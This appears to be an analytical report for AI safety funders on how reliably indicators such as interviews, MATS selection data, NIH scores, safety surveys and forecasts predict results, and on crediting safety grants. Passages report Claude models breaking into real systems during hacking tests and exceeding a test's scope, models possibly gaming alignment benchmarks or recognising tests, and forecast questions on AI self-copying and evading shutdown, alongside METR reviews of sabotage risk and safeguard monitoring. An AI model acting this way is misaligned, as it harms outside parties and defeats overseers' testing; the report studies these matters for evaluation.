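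In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as debugging an experiment. Structured interviews predict job performance better than work samples on average, but their accuracy varies more between settings. In the worst tenth of settings, their correlation with performance is below 0.18, compared with 0.21 for work samples. A funder's introductory call with a founder is probably closer to an unstructured interview, which predicts less than half as well as a structured one, and planning the questions in advance would take almost no extra effort.

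Predictions also tend to get worse as the result gets further from what the judge saw. Elliott and Kuncel (2026), in *Signals of Success*, compared teachers' ratings of 4,221 people with how they were doing five to ten years later. The ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with performance at college but only 0.16 with performance at work. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied people training to be both doctors and scientists, and found that their application metrics did not predict how long they took to finish, whether they dropped out, or how much research graduates were doing after their training.

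### MATS's check on its own selection

In an unusually open test of these methods in AI safety, MATS (2026) released 31 analyses of how it chooses fellows, based on five cohorts. During the programme, mentors rate fellows on their skill in the field, how well they carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its aims. MATS wanted to know how well it could have predicted the average of these ratings from fellows' applications.

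According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the answer varied a lot between cohorts. R² is the share of the variation in ratings explained by the application features. The last column gives R² after a standard correction for the number of features.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features used | R² | R² after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | About 0 |
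| 8 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

MATS writes that the features explain less than 25 percent of the variation, which contradicts its own R² for cohorts 8 and 9 but holds after correcting for chance. A formula with nine features fitted to 55 people would have an average R² of about 0.17 even if none of the features were related to the ratings.

In two of the three cohorts, the application predicted later results about as well as the best hiring methods do, with corrected R² values of 0.23 and 0.12, equivalent to correlations of 0.48 and 0.34. In the other cohort, it did no better than chance. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, and the samples are too small to show whether the differences between cohorts are real.

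Range restriction is severe here. In cohort 8, for example, 1,454 people completed an application and mentors later rated 106 fellows. The analysis therefore compares only people MATS had already judged to be among its best applicants, and it can't show how the other 1,348 would have done.

#### The coding test

Applicants to these cohorts also took a timed coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission to the programme and performance once there. The probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant had scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one (the AUC) was between 0.70 and 0.78 in the three cohorts, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. But among fellows, the rank correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

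MATS treats this as strong evidence for dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be the right decision, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Fellows who got in with poor coding scores have usually impressed the reviewers in another way, perhaps with excellent research ideas, and those other strengths can hide a real benefit from being good at coding. MATS could check this more fairly by hiding the coding scores from reviewers for one round and later comparing them with mentors' ratings.

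Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a five-hour research-engineering exercise for some applicants to MATS's cohort 10, and 87 completed it. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation of 0.05 between scores on the exercise and MATS's main application score. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26. The comparison is also limited because everyone who took the exercise had already passed several rounds of selection.

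#### Research plans and publications

Reviewers score the research plan each fellow writes during the programme, and a funder might well use these scores to compare fellowships because they are available within months. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the rank correlation between these scores and mentors' ratings was 0.23 in a cohort of 72 fellows, 0.11 in a cohort of 98 and 0.06 in a cohort of 86. The average is about 0.13, and the true value could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.25. The scores' correlations with later publications were between −0.04 and 0.08.

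The selection of fellows is a less convincing explanation here, because reviewers scored the plans after everyone had been admitted. MATS suggests that the plan scores may reflect something mentors don't rate, such as whether a project would reduce risk from AI. If so, a mismatch with mentors' ratings would not count against the scores, but funders would still need other evidence that good plans lead to good work. The publication result is less informative for cohort 9, whose members had only about six months to publish.

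Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of success too. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in their scores for four qualities. MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work gives high marks for everything. Four scores from one mentor may therefore contain little more information than a single score.

Applications were somewhat better at predicting who would publish. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS built and tested each formula on the same fellows, and one cohort had only 21 fellows. In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record. People who have published before tend to publish again, and many would presumably have done so without MATS.

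Reading applications carefully seems to help predict mentors' ratings. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, human reviewers' scores explained 16 and 18 percent of the variation in those ratings in two cohorts. Counts of skills that an AI model extracted from applicants' CVs explained only 5 and 6 percent. MATS notes that the comparison is unfair to its newer AI-based system, which also turns those skills into more detailed scores.

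Simple counts of past involvement are even less promising. Among 2,203 applicants to cohort 10, the number of kinds of AI safety activity they listed barely predicted whether any mentor would rank them (AUC 0.525), according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. A question asking applicants to put AI risks in order was a better predictor (AUC 0.646). Both results are about which applicants mentors would choose, not who would do good work. Still, the weak result for activity counts should concern anyone who measures a field-building programme by how many further programmes its alumni attend.

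### First impressions of junior researchers

Grantmakers often rely on senior researchers' impressions of people they have met. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023), an anonymous senior researcher tried to check such impressions. The researcher listed 60 junior people who were already motivated by AI safety when they met, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then rated how promising each seemed now.

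The average change between the researcher's first impressions and later ratings was 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings lay between 5 and 8. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the correlation between them would be about 0.35. The two people the researcher later rated highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

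This was an informal exercise by one person, who reconstructed the first ratings from memory after learning how people's careers had gone. That probably made the early impressions look more accurate than they were.

LawrenceC also describes the early career of Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. Barnes didn't get an interview for an internship at a big technology company, and managers at an AI lab discussed firing her. Stories like this come from people who later succeeded, so they don't show how often a rejection is a mistake, but they suggest that a funder shouldn't treat one rejection as strong evidence against an applicant.

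### Choosing research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has the best data on whether experts can predict which research will succeed. Its panels score each proposal, and NIH converts the score to a percentile, where 0 is the best. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, they found that grants scored about ten percentile points worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. The panels therefore seem to have noticed something that a CV would not show.

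In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained less than 1 percent of the variation in citations. It distinguished grants with above-median citations from the rest with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

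Both findings can be right because a small average difference can exist alongside large variation between individual grants. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point corresponded to about 10 citations, so two grants ten points apart would differ by about 100 citations on average. But across the grants Li and Agha studied, the standard deviation was 574 citations. An average difference of 100 therefore helps little in choosing between two proposals, even though it is clear across thousands of them.

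The two analyses disagree partly because they cover different ranges of scores. Li and Agha included grants with poor scores, and panels are better at separating strong proposals from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. Neither analysis covers proposals that NIH turned down, so neither can show whether some of those would have done better.

Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the best 20 percent of proposals and choose among them at random. That would save reviewers' time but lose the benefit of picking the higher-rated proposals within that group. If Li and Agha's estimate applies, 100 grants would produce about 15 percent fewer citations in total than 100 grants with scores ten points better. A large AI safety funder might reasonably fund its clear favourites and choose at random among the proposals its reviewers can hardly separate. The random choice would also give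 an evaluator a fair comparison group.

AI safety reviewers may find it harder to judge proposals than NIH panels do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers separately compared proposals answering the same question, they preferred the same one only 53 percent of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was very confident after this discussion, researchers who had not taken part in it agreed with that researcher 68 percent of the time.

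Researchers can often disagree about which proposal is better and still choose correctly more often than chance. If each researcher has the same chance, a, of picking the better proposal, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53 percent would then mean that each is right 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 68 percent would mean 80 percent. Those figures are too high if the researchers tend to make the same mistakes. However, all the proposals came from one AI system and may have been unusually close in quality. A funder's real applications probably differ more, which could make them easier to compare.

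The easiest improvement for a funder is to record how confident each reviewer is. Baig and colleagues found that only researchers' confident preferences after discussion clearly beat chance, so a funder probably shouldn't let several low-confidence preferences decide between two grants.

### Predicting accidents

Workplace accidents are common enough for researchers to test whether indicators predict them. Many companies survey workers about safety climate, meaning how seriously workers think the organization takes safety. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies and found that a work group's shared safety climate was more closely associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor it examined.

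That association doesn't show which came first. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterward. For the safety climate of a whole organization, past injuries predicted survey answers better than the answers predicted future injuries. Both correlations were modest, between −0.2 and −0.3. Presumably people who have just seen a colleague get hurt rate their employer's safety lower.

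The surveys still predicted injuries to some extent, especially when they asked whether managers were committed to safety. But they predicted injuries less well over longer periods, and some seemed more predictive than they were because their questions overlapped with the injuries they were supposed to predict. An AI safety funder could learn something from an anonymous survey asking a developer's staff whether their managers would delay a release because of a safety concern. But the scores might fall after an embarrassing incident and recover as people forgot it, even if the underlying danger hadn't changed.

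Incident counts are no easier to interpret, because organizations differ in how honestly they report incidents. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) studied 38 companies working on a large American construction site. Companies with a poor safety climate failed to report 81 percent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good one. A funder who looked only at the official figures could easily have preferred the companies with a poor safety climate.

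Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are even easier to leave out. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that better-led hospital nursing teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to talk about them. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) found that staff tended to rate safety culture higher at English hospitals that reported more incidents, but there was no apparent link between reporting and death rates.

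The incident reports that SB 53 requires will be ambiguous in the same way. A developer that files many reports might be careless, or it might be looking harder and hiding less. An auditor could help distinguish the two by planting incidents. If the auditor arranges for AI agents to break a rule 20 times in a test environment and the company's staff report 15 of those violations, the auditor can estimate what share of other incidents the company's reports leave out.

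#### Texas City

An accurate count can still mislead if it measures the wrong danger. In 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. On March 23, 2005, an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire.

The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that relying on the injury rate had given BP a false picture of how safe its processes were. Injury rates mostly reflect frequent, minor accidents such as falls and cuts. A company can reduce those with handrails and protective gloves while its pressure vessels and alarms deteriorate. The Board found much better warnings in the unit's history, which included eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack in the years before the explosion.

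This is only one disaster, and investigators looking back will always find some warning that people missed. Low injury rates may be a good sign at most refineries. Even so, an AI company that reduces its chatbot's rude or inaccurate answers may likewise have done nothing about the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. A closer equivalent to the eight releases would be cases where a model got past a safeguard meant to prevent a catastrophe and only luck prevented serious harm.

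### Predicting how countries would cope with a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index is a closer parallel to the problem of AI catastrophe, because it rated countries' readiness for something rare. In October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, it gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for abilities such as detecting outbreaks and treating the sick. The United States came first and Britain second, and both went on to have very high death tolls.

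An early study by Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well rich countries responded to COVID-19. Another, *Rethinking Pandemic Preparation* by Aitken, Chin and colleagues (2020), found that the index did predict the burden of the disease, but in the wrong direction, with countries rated as better prepared faring worse.

But these comparisons had two serious problems. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. They also test more and keep better records, so they miss fewer deaths. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a Predictor of COVID-19 Excess Mortality*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to address both problems by using estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusting for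 age and national income. With these changes, countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

This only partly restores the case for the index. The result did not hold when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist, and several of them had worked on the index. Better preparation probably did help, but the evidence depends heavily on how deaths are counted. The index also could not measure whether a government would use its abilities or whether people would trust its advice.

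AI safety funders face a similar problem when they use scorecards of AI developers' published safety policies. The developers with the most detailed policies may also have the most capable models, and so the most opportunity to cause harm. If one of them had the first serious accident, its high score would look worthless, perhaps unfairly. Epidemiologists could at least use data on millions of deaths from almost every country to correct their comparison.

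### How the indicators compare

The table uses several measures of strength, so it isn't a ranking. The last column gives the closest equivalent a funder could use, but being listed there isn't evidence that the equivalent works.

| Indicator | Later result | How well it predicted | Closest AI safety equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | Job performance | Moderately (correlation 0.42) | Asking every founder or applicant the same scored questions |
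| Work samples | Job performance | Moderately (0.33) | A paid trial task, such as reproducing a safety experiment |
| Years of experience | Job performance | Hardly at all (0.07) | Years spent in AI safety |
| Teachers' ratings | Job performance 5 to 10 years later | Weakly (0.16) | References from a fellowship mentor |
| MATS application features | Mentors' ratings | Inconsistently (R² of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26, lower after correction) | Direct evidence from AI safety |
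| MATS research-plan scores | Mentors' ratings and publications | Weakly for ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06); not for publications | Direct evidence from AI safety |
| A senior researcher's first impression | The same researcher's later opinion | Accurate on average, with large individual errors | Direct evidence from AI safety, but from one person's memory |
| NIH review scores | Citations | Clearly on average; hardly at all among the best proposals | Reviewers' scores for safety research proposals |
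| Safety climate surveys | Later injuries | Modestly; past injuries predicted survey answers better | Anonymous surveys of AI developers' staff |
| Number of incident reports | Hospital death rates | No apparent link; more reports went with a better safety culture | Incident reports under SB 53 |
| Injury rate | A major refinery explosion | Misleading at Texas City | Counts of minor chatbot failures |
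| Global Health Security Index | COVID-19 deaths | No link or the wrong direction at first; protective after one set of adjustments | Scorecards of developers' safety policies |

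## Connecting safety work to the chance of catastrophe

Funders cannot learn from any of these indicators whether a developer made a model safer because of a grantee's work, or whether a catastrophe became less likely as a result. The first question sometimes has a documented answer. For the second, funders have to rely on outside reviews and forecasts, which are weak evidence about any particular grant.

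### Finding out whether anyone used the work

A report can be widely read without changing any decision. An evaluator should therefore start from a decision, such as a developer postponing a release, and find out what the decision-makers had planned before they saw the grantee's work.

| Level of use | Evidence to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone read the work | Meeting notes, or questions from officials | Officials read a lot that they never act on |
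| An organization adopted it | The test or standard appears in its own procedures | It may have replaced something just as good |
| A decision changed | A dated plan from before the work arrived, and the plan that replaced it | The change may already have been under discussion |
| The work caused the change | Accounts from the people who decided, and a check on who else told them the same thing | A company may credit outsiders in order to look responsive |

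METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, reached the first level. On November 27, 22 days after it came out, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about it. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that the findings were serious, but declined to give the committee the unredacted version. Nobody has yet reported a decision that the assessment changed.

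Founders Pledge reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted a data format from the EvalEval Coalition that makes test results comparable across models. It does not report what the Center used before or whether the new format has affected any decision. Founders Pledge's $63,000 grant pays for a public dashboard of test results. The Center seems to have adopted the format before the grant, so the grant probably did not lead to the adoption.

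A better case comes from a mistake that Anthropic admitted. In July 2026 it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to share with METR then found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic told those affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found nothing else as serious.

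This is good evidence of influence because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing oversight. Having to hand over the records was enough to make Anthropic look again, so METR didn't have to find the problem itself. But Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts eventually, and the effect on the risk of catastrophe was probably small because the search turned up only one more past incident.

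Another case had both benefits and harms. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The Institute no longer allows internet access by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes the company made in the month after the incidents and identifies two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

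A funder couldn't credit those changes to the Institute alone, because they also followed the three incidents from July, and Anthropic had described both faults in earlier publications. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. Safety funders hope for such sacrifices, but these have too many possible causes to credit to one tester.

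Timing alone is even weaker evidence. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. The next report, in August, had a new threshold for automated AI research and new arrangements for reviewing such reports. METR's criticism may have contributed, but a company that revises its policy every few months would probably have changed something anyway.

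### Why a safe year is weak evidence for safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR reviewed this assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

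That distinction matters a great deal for crediting safety work. A simple model of the risk multiplies three probabilities:

risk = c × m × f

Here c is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, m is the chance that such a model would try, and f is the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If c is 1 percent, m is 10 percent and f is 50 percent, the risk is their product, 0.05 percent. With no safeguards, f would be 100 percent and the risk would be 0.1 percent, which many people would also call low. A low total risk is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards work.

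If capabilities grow until c is 50 percent, the risk is 2.5 percent with the safeguards and 5 percent without them, so the same safeguards remove 50 times as much risk as before. METR's verdict therefore means that funders can't credit work on safeguards for today's low risk. That work could still have value, but most of it would come later.

Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that these filters did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. No biological catastrophe followed. This isn't evidence that the filters are useless, because contractors are probably much less likely than the general public to want a weapon. But it does mean that the absence of a catastrophe from filtered traffic is not much evidence that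 the filters worked.

The protection that comes from limited capabilities may not last. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier. Since then, Anthropic has raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR also found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

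Anthropic's argument relies only partly on safeguards. Its report claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also warns that capabilities could change suddenly as models get bigger.

METR's verdict is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. A deeper investigation might give the safeguards more credit, but it could also give them less, since examples missing from the public report had already made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

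A funder could reasonably credit METR with helping people understand the risk, which is different from reducing it. To learn about safeguards, someone has to test them against an opponent stronger than current models. For example, a developer can ask skilled hackers to play a hostile model and count how often they get past the monitoring. That gives a rough estimate of f without waiting for c to rise.

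### What forecasters can say about catastrophe

Some researchers ask people to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. A grant that cuts the risk by a given proportion is therefore worth about eight times as much by the experts' estimate as by the superforecasters'.

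It would help to know which group forecasts better. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

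Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's views about long-term risk. The experts' better record on AI progress is some reason to take their concern seriously, but someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve could still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

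#### Events that would change a forecast

A funder could ask forecasters which near-term events would most change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding such events, which it calls conditional trees. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 given different answers to those questions.

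*CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models can find questions of this kind, sets out the underlying formula. If q is the chance that the event happens, p₁ is the forecast of catastrophe if it does, and p₀ is the forecast if it doesn't, the overall forecast is

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that testers find a certain dangerous ability by 2030. If forecasters would put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent if testers find it and 1 percent if they don't, their current forecast should be 1.4 percent. A question is informative if these two conditional forecasts are far apart and neither answer to the question is almost certain.

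The average conditional-tree question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That is a big improvement in choosing questions, though it is based on the judgements of eight people. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened to the public the four most informative questions and the extinction question, which is due to close in 2100.

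The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to use such questions to settle a disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes its study of 22 people, in which the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even a top question was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

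Changing a good predictor of harm doesn't always reduce the harm, as CAST showed with irregular heartbeats. If METR found such abilities, forecasters would think a catastrophe more likely, but stopping METR from looking for them wouldn't reduce the risk.

#### Scoring a grant

A forecast of how an event would change the risk is more useful for scoring grants when the event is a safeguard. In 2025 the institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, then fell to 0.4 percent with a set of safeguards in place, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

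Now suppose a funder thinks that a grant to a policy group would raise the chance of those safeguards being adopted from 30 to 31 percent. If AI has reached that level, the yearly risk without the grant is

0.30 × 0.4% + 0.70 × 1.5% = 1.170%,

and with the grant it is

0.31 × 0.4% + 0.69 × 1.5% = 1.159%.

The grant's score is the difference, a cut of 0.011 percentage points a year. The funder could compare that with another grant's score on the same question.

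The one-point rise is the funder's own guess, and doubling it doubles the score. The score is also valid only if the safeguards cause the fall from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. Forecasters asked about a policy may instead estimate how risky the world would be if the policy were adopted, which partly depends on why it was adopted. Governments often tighten the rules after something has gone wrong, so a world with strict new laws could be more dangerous than one without them even if the laws help.

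Small errors in the forecasts also matter a lot. If the 1.5 and the 0.4 each had a typical error of half a percentage point, and the errors were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 2.5 points. Asking the same people both questions helps, because someone who is too gloomy about one tends to be too gloomy about the other, and those errors partly cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other.

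The problem is much worse for extinction. A good grant might cut the risk from 0.3800 to 0.3799 percent, and nobody has reliable intuitions about such a small difference. If asked about it directly, forecasters would probably either report no change or round to 0.37 percent, which would overstate the effect a hundredfold. They also can't learn from practice. A researcher would need about 10,000 resolved questions to show, by the usual standards, that events someone calls 0.1 percent likely really happen 0.2 percent of the time, and the tournament has only 38.

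*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes a method called reciprocal scoring for questions that won't be resolved in time to check forecasts. Top forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's judgements, including judgements about how much different measures would reduce a risk. This gives them a reason to think carefully about such questions. But because the method rewards agreement, forecasters who share a mistaken assumption will score well by repeating it.

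The institute's newer work includes a panel that repeatedly asks experts to forecast AI progress. If their forecasts shifted in the month after a new law passed, that would be some sign that they thought the law mattered. But several other things usually happen in AI in the same month, so a funder would also have to ask the experts why they changed their forecasts.

### When safety work raises the risk

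Some safety work also makes AI more capable or more useful to customers, which could lead to dangerous systems sooner. The scores so far do not account for this possible harm.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which answers are better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards getting AI to do what people want. It later helped make ChatGPT a popular product, and critics think this helped set off a race between companies. Paul Christiano, who led that research, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly and was worthwhile overall. Both sides are guessing how long companies would have taken to find something similar.

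The same confusion affects measures of progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored dozens of models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A lab could therefore report a big gain in safety when it had only built a more capable model.

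A benchmark like that can still measure something good, such as truthfulness. But companies will raise their scores on it anyway as they make better products, so a grant to raise the score probably adds little. Before crediting a grantee, a funder could check whether the new method improves safety scores among models of about the same general capability.

A further problem with newer models is that their safety scores could rise without the models becoming safer or more capable. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

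#### People who join AI companies

Talent programmes can also supply people to the companies building the most powerful models. A common defence is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so adding a safety researcher matters more than adding a capabilities researcher. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each. The number of capabilities workers per safety worker falls from 10 to 7. MATS's career data look much better than an even split, with about eight alumni working in safety for each one in capabilities.

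Critics reply that the ratio is the wrong measure if safety methods have to be ready by the time AI reaches some dangerous level, because extra capabilities researchers bring that day closer. In the example, capabilities researchers of average productivity would speed up capabilities work by 5 percent, while the safety field would grow by 50 percent, so more safety work would still get done in time. For the programme to reduce the amount of safety work done in time, its capabilities researchers would have to be more than ten times as productive as the average. That seems unlikely for most fellows, but a few founders or research leaders might be that productive. Some safety work, such as passing laws, also can't be sped up by adding people.

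Placements on developers' safety teams are harder to judge. Those teams can study unreleased models and influence decisions directly, but they may also make their employer more successful. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence at the frontier. He points to choices that had drawbacks for the company, such as Anthropic's strong biological safeguards and its part in passing SB 53.

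Nathan Calvin, whose criticism prompted the reply, had pointed out as contrary evidence that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and has dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has made real sacrifices, but thinks its approach is enough only if the problems turn out to be solvable that way. Funders should count many of these placements as some of the most valuable if they accept Amodei's theory, and as harmful if they reject it.

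#### Reassurance without safety

Apollo's worry about false confidence also applies to reviews of whole companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too closely tied to Anthropic and wholly dependent on it for access, so presenting METR as a check could help the company avoid real oversight. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them, and that its building also hosts some of them.

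METR's record suggests that it doesn't automatically approve companies' claims. It publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and questioned whether a threshold had been crossed in November. Gyges has a stronger case about authority. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it didn't ask for any redactions, and in METR's assessment of research speed, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

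One sign of false reassurance would be a company or minister citing METR as agreeing that the risk is low, without mentioning that METR's main reason was the AI's limited capability.

#### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The most disputed grant in the field raises nearly all these issues. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky.

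Defenders can argue that the money made little difference to how fast AI advanced. OpenAI had launched in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in 2019. In return, a funder worried about catastrophe gained a say in governing what became the best-known AI company. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021.

But not all the pledged money was paid. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy's grant may have been about a fifth of the total. The grant came when OpenAI was small, and a safety-minded funder's approval may have helped it recruit people who would otherwise have hesitated. The influence also failed its biggest test, in November 2023, when Toner and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees and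 investors revolted, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

Despite the failure, the grant may still have been a good bet, since a modest chance of steering OpenAI at a critical moment could have been worth $30 million. Nobody knows what the board would have done without Karnofsky, or whether OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere in 2017. A fair-minded person could conclude from the public evidence that the grant helped or that it did harm, so any estimated range for its effect should include negative values.

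## Putting numbers on the whole chain

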